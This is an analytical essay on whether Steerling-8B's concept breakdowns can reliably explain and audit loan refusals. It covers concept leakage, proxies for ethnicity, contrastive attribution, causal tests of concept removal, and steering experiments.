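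Parisini and colleagues also trained models on two yes-or-no concepts, where the right answer was yes if either was true. When the concept labels had as much weight in training as the answer, the values of the first concept already varied with the second concept and with the answer. When the labels had a hundredth of the weight, the values resembled the answer more than the concept they were named after. Across their experiments, the two scores predicted better than earlier measures how models would perform after someone corrected their concept values.

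They identify four main causes of leakage, and Steerling-8B is plausibly exposed to all of them:

- **Weak supervision.** Its labels cover whole chunks and are sometimes only loosely relevant.
- **Missing concepts.** No library covers everything that affects a loan decision.
- **Concept variables that can hold too much.** Its activations are graded, and there are a great many of them.
- **A final step of the wrong form.** Steerling-8B adds up contributions, but a lender may care about debt mainly when income is low. A model that can only add has a reason to store that combination inside one of the activations.

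This argument gives a reason to expect leakage, but only a measurement could show how much there is. Parisini and colleagues recommend measuring it routinely during model development. None of the four interpretability metrics that Madsen and colleagues report measures leakage for the known concepts, so a regulator could reasonably ask for both leakage scores, calculated on loan applications.

The scores would need careful interpretation. Practically every loan application would get the label "income", so the label can't be used to tell which ones should be refused. If the "income" variable reflects the size of the income, that counts as leakage by this definition, but a lender would want the variable to contain that information.

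Some papers defend leakage, including *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). Leakage can make a model more accurate, as the experiment with the missing third concept showed, so a lender that only wanted good predictions might welcome it. It becomes a problem when the lender offers the concept names as evidence, because the same mechanism that stores the size of an income under "income" can store ethnicity under "neighbourhood".

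### How well Steerling-8B's defences work

Guide Labs' most direct defence is to replace the model's own activations with the correct labels during part of training, and this seems to matter a lot. In a test on a smaller model, known concept alignment reached about 3.7 when the replacement continued half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when Guide Labs phased it out early. Alignment stayed high when Guide Labs phased it out of the full model during mid-training, so the names may stay accurate once training has established them. But alignment doesn't measure what activates a concept, so we can't tell whether leakage increased at that point.

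The independence loss penalises overlap between known and unknown concepts, but it offers limited protection against misleading concept names. In the main training run, it adjusted only the unknown concepts and treated the known ones as fixed. It could stop an unknown concept from repeating information stored under "neighbourhood", but it couldn't remove ethnicity from "neighbourhood". It might even have made the problem worse by discouraging the unknown concepts from representing ethnicity separately. It also never compares known concepts with each other, so it wouldn't detect information about race stored under "neighbourhood" or "delinquency".

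This loss measures only linear overlap, and removing that may not be enough either. Mahinpei and colleagues tested a method that removes all correlation between concept variables, and they could still predict each concept from the variables meant for the others.

Even the overlap that the loss does target was hard to control. It stayed near zero for the first two-thirds of the main run, then rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to two changes that happened at the same time. The training software was hiding a growing share of the tokens, up to about 80%, and the model was relying more on its own activations and less on the correct labels. They had seen no sign of this in their small-scale tests.

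Mid-training, which hid less text and added a second penalty on overlap between the known concepts and the residual, reduced the overlap. But training on instructions then raised it above the earlier peak. The measure has no natural unit, so it's hard to say how serious this is. Still, the increase suggests that a lender that trained the model further on its own loan files would need to repeat all of these measurements.

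### A "neighbourhood" variable that carries ethnicity

Two applicants might have identical finances, as in the paired applications in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, but live in different neighbourhoods. The neighbourhoods have similar incomes, but one has a large minority population and the other is mostly White. Both applications describe a neighbourhood, so the label is correct for both. The activation at the token "deny" can still differ between them, because the concept loss leaves it largely unconstrained.

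Suppose the activation is 0.6 for the first applicant and 0.2 for the second, and the product of the concept's direction and the weights for "deny" is 0.5. "Neighbourhood" then adds 0.3 to the logit of "deny" for the first applicant and 0.1 for the second. If everything else adds 4.1 for both, the logits are 4.4 and 4.2. If both applicants have the same logit for "approve" and it is between those values, the model denies the first applicant and approves the second.

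The invented table shows the first applicant's breakdown, in which "neighbourhood" accounts for 7% of the score and looks unimportant. Every number in it is correct. A notice that gave delinquency and income as the main reasons would match the table but omit the only difference between the two applicants.

Discrimination can also happen without leakage. Suppose the variable contained only legitimate facts about the neighbourhood, such as local house prices. If minority applicants mostly live where prices are low, the model could still refuse them more often. Parisini and colleagues' scores wouldn't detect this, because they measure only information beyond what the true concept reveals, and in such a city house prices themselves reveal something about ethnicity. A lender with perfect leakage scores would still have to compare its refusal rates across ethnic groups.

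### Why a zero for "race" proves little

Powered by AI's *Guide Labs debuts a new kind of interpretable LLM* gives lending as an example of an industry that needs more controllable models, because a model should consider an applicant's financial records but not their race. A lender could not prove that its model ignored race just by showing that a concept called "race" contributed nothing to "deny", because race could have affected the decision in several ways without that concept contributing.

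The 38 demographic labels mark *references* to demographic groups. If an application never states the applicant's race, the annotator has nothing to label, even if the surname, the address and a line about working for a particular church make it easy to guess. The variable is trained to stay inactive for such text, so we should expect a zero whether or not the model has inferred the applicant's race.

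The zero could also mean only that "race" was not among the 32 known concepts kept for each token, in which case its effect would be in the residual. Information about race could equally be in the unknown concepts.

Race might also change how the model interprets the rest of the application. Suppose the layers before the concept module treat the same late payment as more serious when the applicant seems to belong to a minority. The activation of "Delinquency" might then rise from 0.6 to 0.8, and its contribution from 0.9 to 1.2. The breakdown would list the extra 0.3 due to race under "Delinquency", which is a legitimate reason for refusing credit.

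A score above zero would be ambiguous too. If the application form has a standard question about ethnicity, that question alone might activate the "race" concept, even for applicants who left it blank.

A better check is to try to predict ethnicity from each concept's activation, using many applications from people whose ethnicity is known. If "delinquency" predicts ethnicity better than the applicants' actual payment records do, its activation contains information that the name doesn't describe. In the EU, the new Article 4a of the AI Act may allow lenders to use the ethnicity data this requires. The check would find such information, but the lender would need to intervene on the model to find out whether it affected the refusals.

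### Who names the unknown concepts

Guide Labs names unknown concepts after training by listing the tokens each one raises most and looking for a theme. It also scored every concept for coherence, and the scores were mostly between 0.20 and 0.30 for unknown concepts and between 0.35 and 0.45 for known ones. A language model given the tokens and names rated both groups about equally crisp, at 7 to 8 out of 10.

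Naming a concept by the tokens it raises works well for British spelling, which is a pattern in the output, but is less suitable for explaining a refusal. An unknown concept that strongly raises "deny" will probably also raise "refuse", "decline" and "reject", so someone looking at its tokens might reasonably name it "refusals". That name would be accurate, but it would only restate the model's refusal of the loan without explaining it to the applicant.

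The alternative is to look at the texts that activate a concept and have a language model describe what they have in common. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reviews research on such descriptions and reports that they are often too broad and change with the wording of the prompt and the model that writes them.

In one common test, a second language model reads a description of the variable and predicts when the variable will be active. In a 2023 experiment by Bills and colleagues, GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons (individual internal variables) of an older model, GPT-2 XL. Only about 1,000 of the descriptions, or 0.3%, scored 0.8 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Steerling-8B's unknown concepts should be easier to describe than neurons in ordinary models, which often respond to several unrelated things. Today's language models would presumably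 also write better descriptions than GPT-4 did, but they still couldn't give a short, accurate name to a variable that represents two ideas.

A lender or its vendor would also have a conflict of interest in naming the concepts. The same evidence might fit "inner-city addresses" and "minority neighbourhoods" about equally well, and either company would have an obvious reason to prefer the first. It would be safer for people outside both companies to choose the names without knowing how much each concept contributed to any refusal. It would also be safer for the lender to keep the texts and tokens those people relied on, so that an examiner could dispute the names.

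## From token scores to the reasons for a decision

Even if the examiner has tested the variables called "delinquency", "income" and "neighbourhood" and accepts that their names are accurate, the breakdown is only a list of amounts added to the score of one word. A lender that copied the largest named amounts into a notice would give delinquency as the main reason for the refusal and income as the second, although income favoured approval.

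### Why "deny" and not "approve"

The model scored "deny" and "approve" from the same hidden state, and the formula for splitting a logit works for any token. So the lender can also split the logit of "approve" and subtract one breakdown from the other.

| Part of the hidden state | Contribution to "deny" | Contribution to "approve" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency (known) | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
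| Income (known) | 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Neighbourhood (known) | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| All unknown concepts | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Residual | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Total | 4.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

"Deny" scored 1.2 higher than "approve", which made it e^1.2, or about 3.3, times as likely. Delinquency accounted for most of that gap. Income added 0.8 to "deny" but 1.1 to "approve", so on balance it favoured approval. Neighbourhood made up only 7% of the score for "deny", but it contributed 0.6 to the gap because it also lowered the score for "approve". An examiner looking for discrimination should start with the last column.

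The subtraction can also help the lender. Unknown concepts supplied 34% of the score for "deny", but they raised the score for "approve" almost as much. Applying the concept contribution formula to the last column raises the named concepts' share from 52% to 78%, though in another case the share might fall.

The first column alone can't explain the choice, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and part of a concept's contribution can be such an amount. Suppose we made a second model by adding the same list of numbers to every token's weights, so that "income" adds 0.5 more to every token's logit for this applicant. The second model's token probabilities would match the first's on every application. But in the second model, income adds 1.3 to "deny" and ranks above delinquency, even though its contribution to the gap is still −0.3. The ranking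 in the first column therefore depends partly on a feature of the weights that doesn't affect the model's output.

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) made a similar case for explaining why a language model produced one token instead of another. Given the text "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 continued with "barking". Ordinary methods for scoring the input words tend to pick out the word just before the prediction, which mainly shows that a verb ending in "-ing" has to follow. The important word was "dog" when Yin and Neubig asked why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", and "stop" when they asked why it predicted "barking" instead of "walking". For methods that give each input word a contribution to a logit, *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) subtracts the contribution to the rival token from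 the contribution to the chosen one, as in the table above.

Yin and Neubig also tested whether the contrast helps people predict the model's choice. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw a text and two possible next words, and guessed which one GPT-2 preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. One explanation method raised this to 64.0%, and its contrastive version to 65.6%. For a second method, the figures were 63.1% and 64.6%. The contrast helped both times, but the gains were small, and people who guess correctly two times in three don't understand the model very well. The explanations scored input words, so the result applies to concepts only by analogy.

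The explanation for "deny" depends on which alternative output the lender compares it with. If the system could also output "refer", to send a file to a loan officer, the reasons for "deny" instead of "refer" might differ from the reasons for "deny" instead of "approve". Comparing "deny" with "decline" would explain only the choice of wording, because both words mean the same decision. A prompt that permits only two answers avoids most of this problem, though the lender would still have to deal with variants such as "Deny" and "denied".

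Guide Labs' published method doesn't compare the token the model produced with a rival token. Madsen and colleagues rank concepts by how much they contributed to the tokens the model produced, and say the ranking identifies which concepts drove the output. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) makes the same claim about audits of harmful outputs. By that method, "income" would be one of the concepts that drove this refusal. Comparing against a rival token would correct this with one extra calculation, so a regulator could reasonably insist on it.

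### From a topic to a reason

Even after the subtraction, "delinquency 1.1" is a topic with a number attached. Madsen and colleagues define concept attribution as finding the "topics/ideas" responsible for an output, and their concepts range from politics to sarcasm. A reason for refusing a loan is a statement about the applicant that can be true or false, such as "your income is too low for the amount you asked to borrow". The applicant can dispute that statement, but can't dispute the concept "income", because it leaves out the figure in the model's input, whether that figure was too low, and by what standard.

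Explanations based on the fields of an application have an advantage over concept-based ones. Many of them use SHAP, which divides the difference between one prediction and an average prediction among the inputs. In an example from *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025), a refused applicant has a credit score of 580, which contributes −0.35, and an annual income of $28,000, which contributes −0.25. A language model turns these into a sentence that includes the credit score and income, which the applicant can check against a credit report and a payslip. With a concept, the lender first has to find out which lines of the application activated it.

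Research on credit models suggests that a field's name does not reliably show whether the field raises or lowers a model's score. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) compared three language models with LightGBM, a conventional machine learning model, on the same loan records. A higher interest rate raised LightGBM's estimate of the chance that the borrower would repay, but lowered the estimates of all three language models. Small language models also could not reliably describe how they used a field. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) asked four of them whether each field had a positive, negative or neutral impact. Averaged over three financial tasks, their answers matched the direction measured with SHAP between 25% and 57% of the time, while guessing would give 33%. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues suspect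 that the models relied on what the field's name suggests.

The direction of a field's effect can also vary between applicants. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a conventional credit model and measured how often each field pushed the predicted risk in its more common direction. Income did so 53% of the time, almost an even split. They consider some of this variation sensible, since an income that is adequate for a small loan may be too low for a large one.

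Steerling-8B's concepts can't change direction in this way, because only their activations vary between applicants, and activations are never negative. If "income" favours approval for one applicant, it can't favour refusal for another, however little they earn. A low income can count against an applicant only by making "income" less active or by acting through another part of the hidden state.

So the lender also has to compare applicants. Suppose "income" contributed −0.9 to the gap on average among people whom the model narrowly approved, but −0.3 for the refused applicant. Income still favoured approval in this run, but by 0.6 less than it did on average for the approved group. That makes it a plausible reason for the refusal, in the sense that the official commentary on Regulation B uses for points systems. If a notice lists "income" without further explanation, the applicant can't tell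 whether it is based on this comparison or merely repeats the misleading first column of the table.

### Turning the scores into sentences

Pratama and Tseng tested the increasingly popular idea of having a language model write the reason for a decision. They gave Phi-2, a small model, the four factors with the largest contributions to a prediction, including whether each one raised or lowered the risk, and told it to explain them in two or three sentences.

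In one case, an applicant who earned $92,000 a year wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the credit model estimated a 94% probability of default. Phi-2's explanation attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income, venture and home ownership status. According to the contributions, age, income and venture had slightly reduced the risk, and age wasn't among the four factors supplied. Phi-2 didn't mention the size of the loan, which had by far the largest contribution. The explanation was fluent and would probably satisfy a busy loan officer.

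Pratama and Tseng acknowledge that one case can't show how often this happens. A current model would presumably copy the signs more reliably than Phi-2. Their remedy is still worth using because it takes little effort. Software checks that every factor in the text was among those supplied, that each has the right direction, and that the text mentions the largest one. If a check fails, the lender sends a fixed template instead.

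These checks compare the sentence with the scores, so they are only as reliable as the scores. "Your income counted against you" would pass if the software used the raw contribution of 0.8 to "deny", but fail if it used the difference of −0.3. A lender that prefers the comparison with other applicants would need to include that comparison in both the sentence and the check.

Pratama and Tseng found another problem that checking the wording would not catch. Their data included a loan grade, which reflected the applicant's record of past defaults. The model relied heavily on the grade and hardly at all on the separate field for past defaults, which ranked sixteenth of seventeen. A notice based on the contributions would therefore leave out past defaults, even though they had influenced the outcome through the grade. Pratama and Tseng conclude that such a notice could describe the model accurately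 and still be misleading about the decision. The same could happen with concepts. If "creditworthiness" absorbed the effect of a missed payment, "delinquency" might contribute almost nothing.

### Answers longer than one word

The table covers a single token, and Guide Labs' totals for whole chunks of output can look different. Suppose the model writes "deny" and then a sentence about late payments. If "delinquency" adds 1.2 at "deny" and 2.0 at each of three later words, its total is 7.2, and five-sixths of that comes from the wording of the explanation. If "neighbourhood" adds 0.3 at "deny" and subtracts 0.3 at a later word, its total is zero, so it drops out of the ranking. The part of each contribution that has no effect on the output also builds up with every token.

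Subtracting a rival's score is harder for longer answers. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. In principle, a lender could compare the probabilities of "deny because of missed payments" and "approve because of steady income". But after the first word, the model's input is different for each answer, and so are its hidden states and activations. The comparison is cleanest at the point where the two answers diverge.

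Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, looked for the first token at which each of several hundred answers from small language models went wrong. Four other models proposed the token, and people checked the proposals. Each wrong token also needed a rival that put the model back on a correct path when substituted for it. The researchers found a suitable pair in 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the test, and concluded that their method needs extending to mistakes that build up over several steps. A one-word loan decision is much easier to analyse, but many lenders will want their model to do more than write one word.

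In particular, they may want it to reason in writing before it gives a verdict. When such a model reaches the verdict, its hidden state contains information from both the application and its own text. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) includes a pair of requests for $73,937 to pay for a vacation, one in casual English and one in formal. For the casual request, the model wrote that a vacation was a "significant red flag" and rejected the application. For the formal one, it wrote that the applicant's financial strength outweighed this concern and approved the application.

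If a lender broke down the score of the rejection, the largest contribution might come from a concept for discretionary spending. That could accurately explain the final token, but not why the outcomes differed, since both applicants wanted a vacation. The outcomes had begun to diverge earlier, when the model wrote "red flag" in only one case. The lender would have to break down those earlier tokens too, and probably wouldn't know which ones mattered without a second version of the application to compare.

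Scoring the application's words instead of the concepts doesn't avoid this problem. *DeltaTrace* (2026) measures how the score of a chosen stretch of output changes when part of the prompt is masked and the model's response is kept the same. If the chosen stretch is only the verdict, the method misses any effect the application had by changing what the model wrote before it. *DeltaTrace* can score the whole response, including the reasoning, but then the wording of the reasoning also counts towards the total. Finding out what the model would have decided after different reasoning requires letting it write that reasoning.

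The simplest precaution is to ask for the verdict first, as Agarwal and colleagues did in their mortgage experiment. In a model that writes from left to right, the score of "deny" then can't depend on the reasons, because the model hasn't written them yet. Steerling-8B can fill in a block in any order, so the score could still depend on the reasons if they share a block with the verdict. Asking for the verdict first might also produce worse decisions, since the model can't work through the file before deciding.

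The reason codes in that experiment again show the difference between a topic and a reason. The nine codes included credit history and employment history, but the prompt contained neither. It gave the applicant's income, some loan details, two ratios and two neighbourhood figures. A model that chose "credit history" would have named a standard topic that nothing in the prompt supported.

### The system around the model

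A lender's decision comes from a system that includes both the model and its prompt, and the prompt can affect the result in ways that have nothing to do with the applicant. In *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (2026), language models decided whether to increase a borrower's debt, reduce it or leave it unchanged. Changing the order of these options affected requests for more debt about as much as changing the stated investment objective. Changing the order of the options in an example of the answer format had a larger effect, of 18.5 points.

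These models were managing a simulated borrower's debt, so the figures don't transfer to decisions about whom to refuse. But a concept breakdown has no row for the order of the options. Any effect of the order would be spread among the named concepts, the unknown concepts and the residual. Since the prompt is the same for everyone, the order isn't a reason that distinguishes one applicant from another, though it could decide a close case.

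Instructions about how to decide are another candidate. *AgentFairBench* (2026) submits loan applications with one instruction changed at a time. The instruction tells the model to decide directly, reason step by step, simulate a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or consider asking for one more piece of information. Another version is about as long as the step-by-step instruction but doesn't ask for reasoning, which helps separate the effect of reasoning from that of a longer prompt. A lender could run the same test before settling on a prompt and again whenever the prompt changes.

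Many systems also search a database and add what they find to the prompt. If a lender's system retrieves the files of similar past applicants, those files can influence the model through their facts or their recorded decisions. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) separates the two by giving models the same past cases marked as approved, marked as denied or with no decision. It also compares unmarked cases whose facts call for approval with unmarked cases whose facts call for denial.

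This matters for a concept breakdown because a past borrower's missed payments could activate "delinquency". The concept's name and its contribution of 1.1 to the gap would both be correct, but a notice that gave delinquency as the main reason would describe the past borrower rather than the applicant. To rule this out, the lender would have to trace the activation to a particular line and check whose file that line came from.

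The lender then has to turn the model's output into a decision. If "deny" and "approve" are the only possible answers, a gap of 1.2 gives "deny" a probability of about 77%. One lender might automatically refuse any applicant above 70%, while another might send everyone below 80% to a loan officer, so the same applicant could get a refusal or a human review with an identical concept table. Pratama and Tseng set the cut-off for their own model at a 36.2% predicted probability of default, so an applicant at 40% would fail there but pass under a cut-off of 50%. The lender chooses the cut-off, and no breakdown of the model's score can justify that choice.

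Even the format in which a computer stores the model's numbers can matter. Tan and colleagues analysed only gaps larger than 1, partly because switching to a more compressed format can change logits by up to about 0.5. The refusal in the table would probably stay the same after such a switch, but at least one of the two applicants from different neighbourhoods, whose logits for "deny" differed by only 0.2, might get a different answer. A lender that tests its model in one format and runs it in another should repeat the breakdown on the version that makes the decisions.

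A loan officer may then follow the output, overrule it or refuse the loan for a reason of their own. To reconstruct a refusal, an examiner would need the exact prompt, any retrieved files, the text the model had written before the verdict, the scores of both answers, the cut-off and a record of what the officer did. Most of this is easy to store at the time but may be impossible to recover a year later, once the lender has changed its prompt and database.

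## Whether the named concepts caused the output

A concept's contribution is an amount in a sum that describes a single run, and "delinquency" has one whether or not it made any difference to the answer. Delinquency caused the refusal only if the answer would have been different with "delinquency" inactive and the rest of the calculation unchanged. An examiner who has a full record of the refusal can test this by rerunning it and changing one thing at a time.

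### Removing concepts from the loan refusal

For the refused applicant, "deny" scored 1.2 higher than "approve". Delinquency added 1.1 to that gap, neighbourhood added 0.6, and everything else together subtracted 0.5. Because the last step is a sum, the examiner can calculate the effect of removing a concept at that step.

| Concepts set to zero | Gap between "deny" and "approve" | Output |
|---|---|---|
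| None | 1.2 | Deny |
| Delinquency | 0.1 | Deny |
| Neighbourhood | 0.6 | Deny |
| Income | 1.5 | Deny |
| Delinquency and neighbourhood | −0.5 | Approve |

Under the most familiar test of causation, something is a cause if the result would not have happened "but for" it. Neither delinquency nor neighbourhood passes this test, because the model still outputs "deny" when only one of them is removed. But the applicant gets the loan when both are removed, so it would be strange to conclude that neither concept contributed to the refusal.

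Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Actual Causation* (2022) gives the example of a neuron that fires if either of two other neurons fires, when both do. The neuron still fires if one of the two is switched off, but not if both are. The refusal has the same form because, given the other amounts in the table, either delinquency or neighbourhood is enough for "deny".

Cases like this are one reason people have proposed alternatives to the but-for test. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl describe a situation with structural equations, which state how each variable depends on others. They work out what would have happened if a variable had been different by replacing its equation with a chosen value and recalculating every variable that depends on it. In the loan case, one equation adds up the five contributions to the gap, and another gives "deny" if the total is above zero.

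Roughly, Halpern and Pearl count something as a cause if it passes the but-for test either in the actual circumstances or under a suitable change to them, with restrictions to stop the change from producing the result by itself. If neighbourhood had contributed nothing, the model would still have output "deny", by a margin of 0.6, and removing delinquency would then have reversed the answer, so delinquency is a cause. The same reasoning with the concepts swapped shows that neighbourhood is a cause too.

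*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) adds the restriction that circumstances may only be held as they actually were. Under this version, the two concepts together are a cause, but neither is a cause by itself, because removing both reverses the answer and removing just one doesn't. The same five numbers therefore give no single-concept cause under the but-for test, two causes under the original definition and one joint cause under the modified one.

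These distinctions would matter in a discrimination dispute. The lender could truthfully say that it would have refused the loan even without the contribution from neighbourhood, but the same is true of delinquency. If the but-for test rules out neighbourhood as a cause, it also rules out delinquency, and the lender can no longer cite its main reason for the refusal. The examiner should ask which test the lender used and whether it applied the same one to every concept.

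The answer also depends on the lender's cut-off. Suppose the lender refuses automatically only when "deny" has a probability above 70%. The original gap of 1.2 gives a probability of 77%. Removing delinquency lowers this to about 52%, and removing neighbourhood lowers it to about 65%. Both are below the cut-off, so each concept is now a but-for cause of the automatic refusal, although the model has not changed.

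An evaluator must also choose what "removing" a concept means. Setting "delinquency" to zero is natural because many applicants have no late payments, but zero is an odd value for "income" because practically every loan application mentions it. Madsen and colleagues recognise the general problem, and their validity condition limits edits to the range of activations the model normally produces, or to values sampled from it.

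A more realistic test would replace the applicant's value with the average for people whom the model narrowly approved. For income, that average was −0.9, and this applicant's value was −0.3. Setting income to zero makes refusal more likely, so by that test a low income never counted against the applicant. Setting it to −0.9 instead reduces the gap from 1.2 to 0.6, and removing delinquency as well brings the gap to −0.5, so by this test income is part of a joint cause with delinquency.

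The table probably doesn't list every joint cause either. The unknown concepts add only 0.1 to the gap, but that is the net effect of up to 128 of them. If one adds 0.2 and the rest together subtract 0.1, then removing that one along with delinquency would also produce an approval. That unknown concept would then belong in the explanation as much as neighbourhood does.

A concept can pass a removal test without being a good explanation. In a different application, for example, a concept called "refusals", which only restates the decision, might add 1.5 to a gap of 1.2. Removing it would reverse the answer, so it would be a but-for cause, but it would tend to pass the test whatever the reason for the refusal. Guide Labs proposes to audit harmful outputs by finding the concepts behind them and then suppressing those concepts. If the output stops, that shows the suppression worked, but it may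 only have blocked the words that expressed a result the model had already computed.

### How the residual can cancel an edit

The removal tests depend on the software leaving the residual unchanged. If it recalculates the residual after removing "delinquency", the residual's contribution to the gap rises by 1.1, from −0.3 to 0.8, and "deny" still leads by 1.2. An examiner could remove every concept this way without changing any output.

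It isn't obvious which version is right. In the module's equations, the concept activations depend on the hidden state, the residual depends on the hidden state and the concepts, and the logits depend on the total of all three. Under those equations, the residual has to change after an edit. "Delinquency" then has a direct effect of 1.1 on the gap and an indirect effect of −1.1 through the residual, so its total effect is zero.

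Halpern and Pearl's approach lets us hold one variable fixed while changing another, but this can produce odd results. In a well-known puzzle, an assassin poisons a king's coffee. A bodyguard notices and adds an antidote that is deadly on its own, and the king survives. Without the poison, the bodyguard would have added nothing and the king would still have survived, so the poison fails the but-for test. But if we keep the antidote in the coffee and remove only the poison, the king dies. Their definition therefore counts the poisoning as a cause of the king's survival, which most people find hard to accept.

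Freezing the residual while removing "delinquency" is a similar move, because the residual takes its value only in response to the concepts. Freezing it can still be used to predict how the model would score the two words if the hidden state lacked the part assigned to "delinquency". But the prediction would be just as accurate for a direction whose name was chosen at random.

A better option is to run the model without the residual. The gap in the loan case would then be 1.5. Removing delinquency would reduce it to 0.4, removing neighbourhood would reduce it to 0.9, and removing both would bring it to −0.2. The pattern is the same as before, but the concepts now determine the score because there is no residual to compensate for the edit. A lender that wants to make causal claims about concepts has good reason to use this version for its decisions, provided it checks that the decisions don't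 get worse.

In its release post, Guide Labs reports that over 84% of the score for each token comes from the concept module. It links this share to causation, arguing that if predictions really flow through concepts, editing them changes what the model does instead of "nudging a side channel". The share doesn't establish that the concepts caused the output, because a concept can have a large contribution and a total effect of zero. Guide Labs also found that removing the residual had little effect on several standard tests, which is much better evidence.

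The company's tool for suppressing concepts wouldn't give the examiner a clean test of removing a concept either. Madsen and colleagues noticed that subtracting a concept's direction also boosts words that the concept had made less likely. When they suppressed "academic and commercial publishing", unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They therefore designed the tool to lower the scores of only those words that the concept makes more likely.

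That design would hide half of the effect of "neighbourhood". The concept adds 0.3 to the score for "deny" and subtracts 0.3 from the score for "approve", so removing it completely would reduce the gap by 0.6. If the tool's strength were set to match the concept's actual contribution, it would lower "deny" by 0.3 and leave "approve" unchanged. The tool also pushes the hidden state away from the concept in earlier layers, which makes its effect harder to predict. The design is reasonable for keeping a topic out of a text, but an examiner checking for discrimination needs software that removes the whole contribution.

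### What happens before and after the last step

Even when the software holds the residual fixed and the logit moves exactly as predicted, the examiner has tested only the last part of the computation. The concept module comes after all 32 layers, so by the time the model calculates an activation for "delinquency", only the scoring remains for that step. The activation can't have helped the earlier layers weigh a late payment against a good income, because it is calculated from their output.

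*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states that a causal explanation of a neural network should provide "a continuous causal chain from cause to effect, without any unexplained gaps". In the loan case, such a chain would start with a line in the application and run through the layers to the activation, the logit and the word "deny". The concept decomposition covers the link from the activation to the logit.

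Madsen and colleagues don't claim much more than this. They describe their interpretability as a "targeted guarantee" for particular questions, and write in their conclusion that a user can edit a concept and verify the "immediate logit-level effect". A regulator needn't insist on a complete chain either, but the facts about the applicant enter in the missing part, and the applicant wants to know about those facts.

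Suppose the examiner blanks out the line about a missed payment and reruns the whole model. Delinquency's contribution to the gap falls from 1.1 to 0.1. The line also affected some unknown concepts, and their net contribution falls from 0.1 to −0.3. The new gap is −0.2, so the model outputs "approve". The missed payment was therefore a but-for cause of the refusal, even though the delinquency concept was not.

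If the earlier layers had instead inferred a poor payment record from the applicant's address, blanking out the missed payment might barely change the activation of "delinquency". Removing the concept would have the same effect on the logit whether the activation came from the payment record or the address. The examiner therefore can't tell which it was from an edit at the last step, even though only the payment record looks like a lawful reason to refuse a loan.

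If the examiner edits "delinquency" when the model writes "deny", the table predicts the scores at that step. It doesn't predict the text that follows, such as the reasons the model gives, because each token becomes part of the input for the next step.

If the edit stays on throughout generation, as it does when someone steers the model, even the prediction for "deny" can fail. Suppose the model would normally write "because of missed payments" before filling in the verdict. With "delinquency" suppressed, it might instead write "because of a short employment history", which would change the hidden state at the verdict. The edit could also change the order in which the model fills in the text. In either case, subtracting 1.1 from the original gap would give the wrong answer.

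A lender can avoid most of this by asking the model for a single word and editing only the step that produces it. For longer answers, the lender would have to have the model rewrite the whole text after each edit.

### What the steering tests found

Guide Labs has published tests of steering, in which it strengthened a concept and examined the resulting text. Steering adds the concept's direction to the hidden state at every position the model hasn't yet filled in, in a chosen layer and every later one. Directions differ in how strongly they affect the vocabulary, so the software scales each one until its largest effect on any token reaches a fixed target.

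*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, February 2026) reports a test for Guide Labs with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. Mistral, a language model which had helped build the concept library, rated how strongly each text expressed the concept and how well written it was. With steering, the average concept score rose from 0.015 to 0.783, and the quality score fell from 1.633 to 1.371.

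Madsen and colleagues later ran a similar test on a version of Steerling-8B from late in its main training run. They picked 72 concepts at random and had the model continue a fixed prompt for 128 tokens. Mistral scored both qualities from 0 to 2. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. The researchers compared steering with putting the concept's name and description in the prompt.

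| Method | Concept score | Quality score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did, but the text was noticeably worse, so prompting had the better combined score. About a third of the concepts, which tended to be less common ones, never became active in the concept module, however strongly Madsen and colleagues injected them. Their explanation is that the model had never encountered an injected direction during training and had no way to respond to it.

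A successful steering test shows that a concept's direction affects the text, but it doesn't show whether the concept's activation, which is what appears in a breakdown, contributed. The injected direction enters the hidden state before the concept module, and with the residual in place the module passes that state on unchanged. The direction can therefore raise the scores of related words even if the concept's activation stays near zero.

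Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to concepts during the four short phases of mid-training that used labels for individual tokens. The software injected a concept at tokens known to express it, and added one penalty for low activation of the concept at those tokens and another for giving too little probability to words typical of the concept.

Madsen and colleagues compared two short training runs that differed only in these phases. The combined score was 1.088 without them and 1.189 with them. Most of the improvement was in the writing score, which rose from 0.989 to 1.139, while the concept score rose from 1.208 to 1.244. The model's results on five general tests hardly changed, so the extra training seems to have done little harm to its general abilities.

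The full mid-training run ended with a concept score of 1.247 and a quality score of 1.064, for a combined score of 1.148. This is better than the previous 1.020 but slightly below the 1.156 that prompting achieved on the earlier version. The average of the combined scores calculated separately for each text rose from 0.843 to 0.963.

Madsen and colleagues dropped the two steering penalties when they trained the model to follow instructions, and they report no steering score for the resulting version. Steering may well still work, but a lender using that version would have to test it.

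These steering tests show that concepts can affect what Steerling-8B writes, but not that a particular concept affected a particular output. Halpern and Pearl's definition is about actual causes, meaning the causes of one event, so the tests don't show that a concept meets it.

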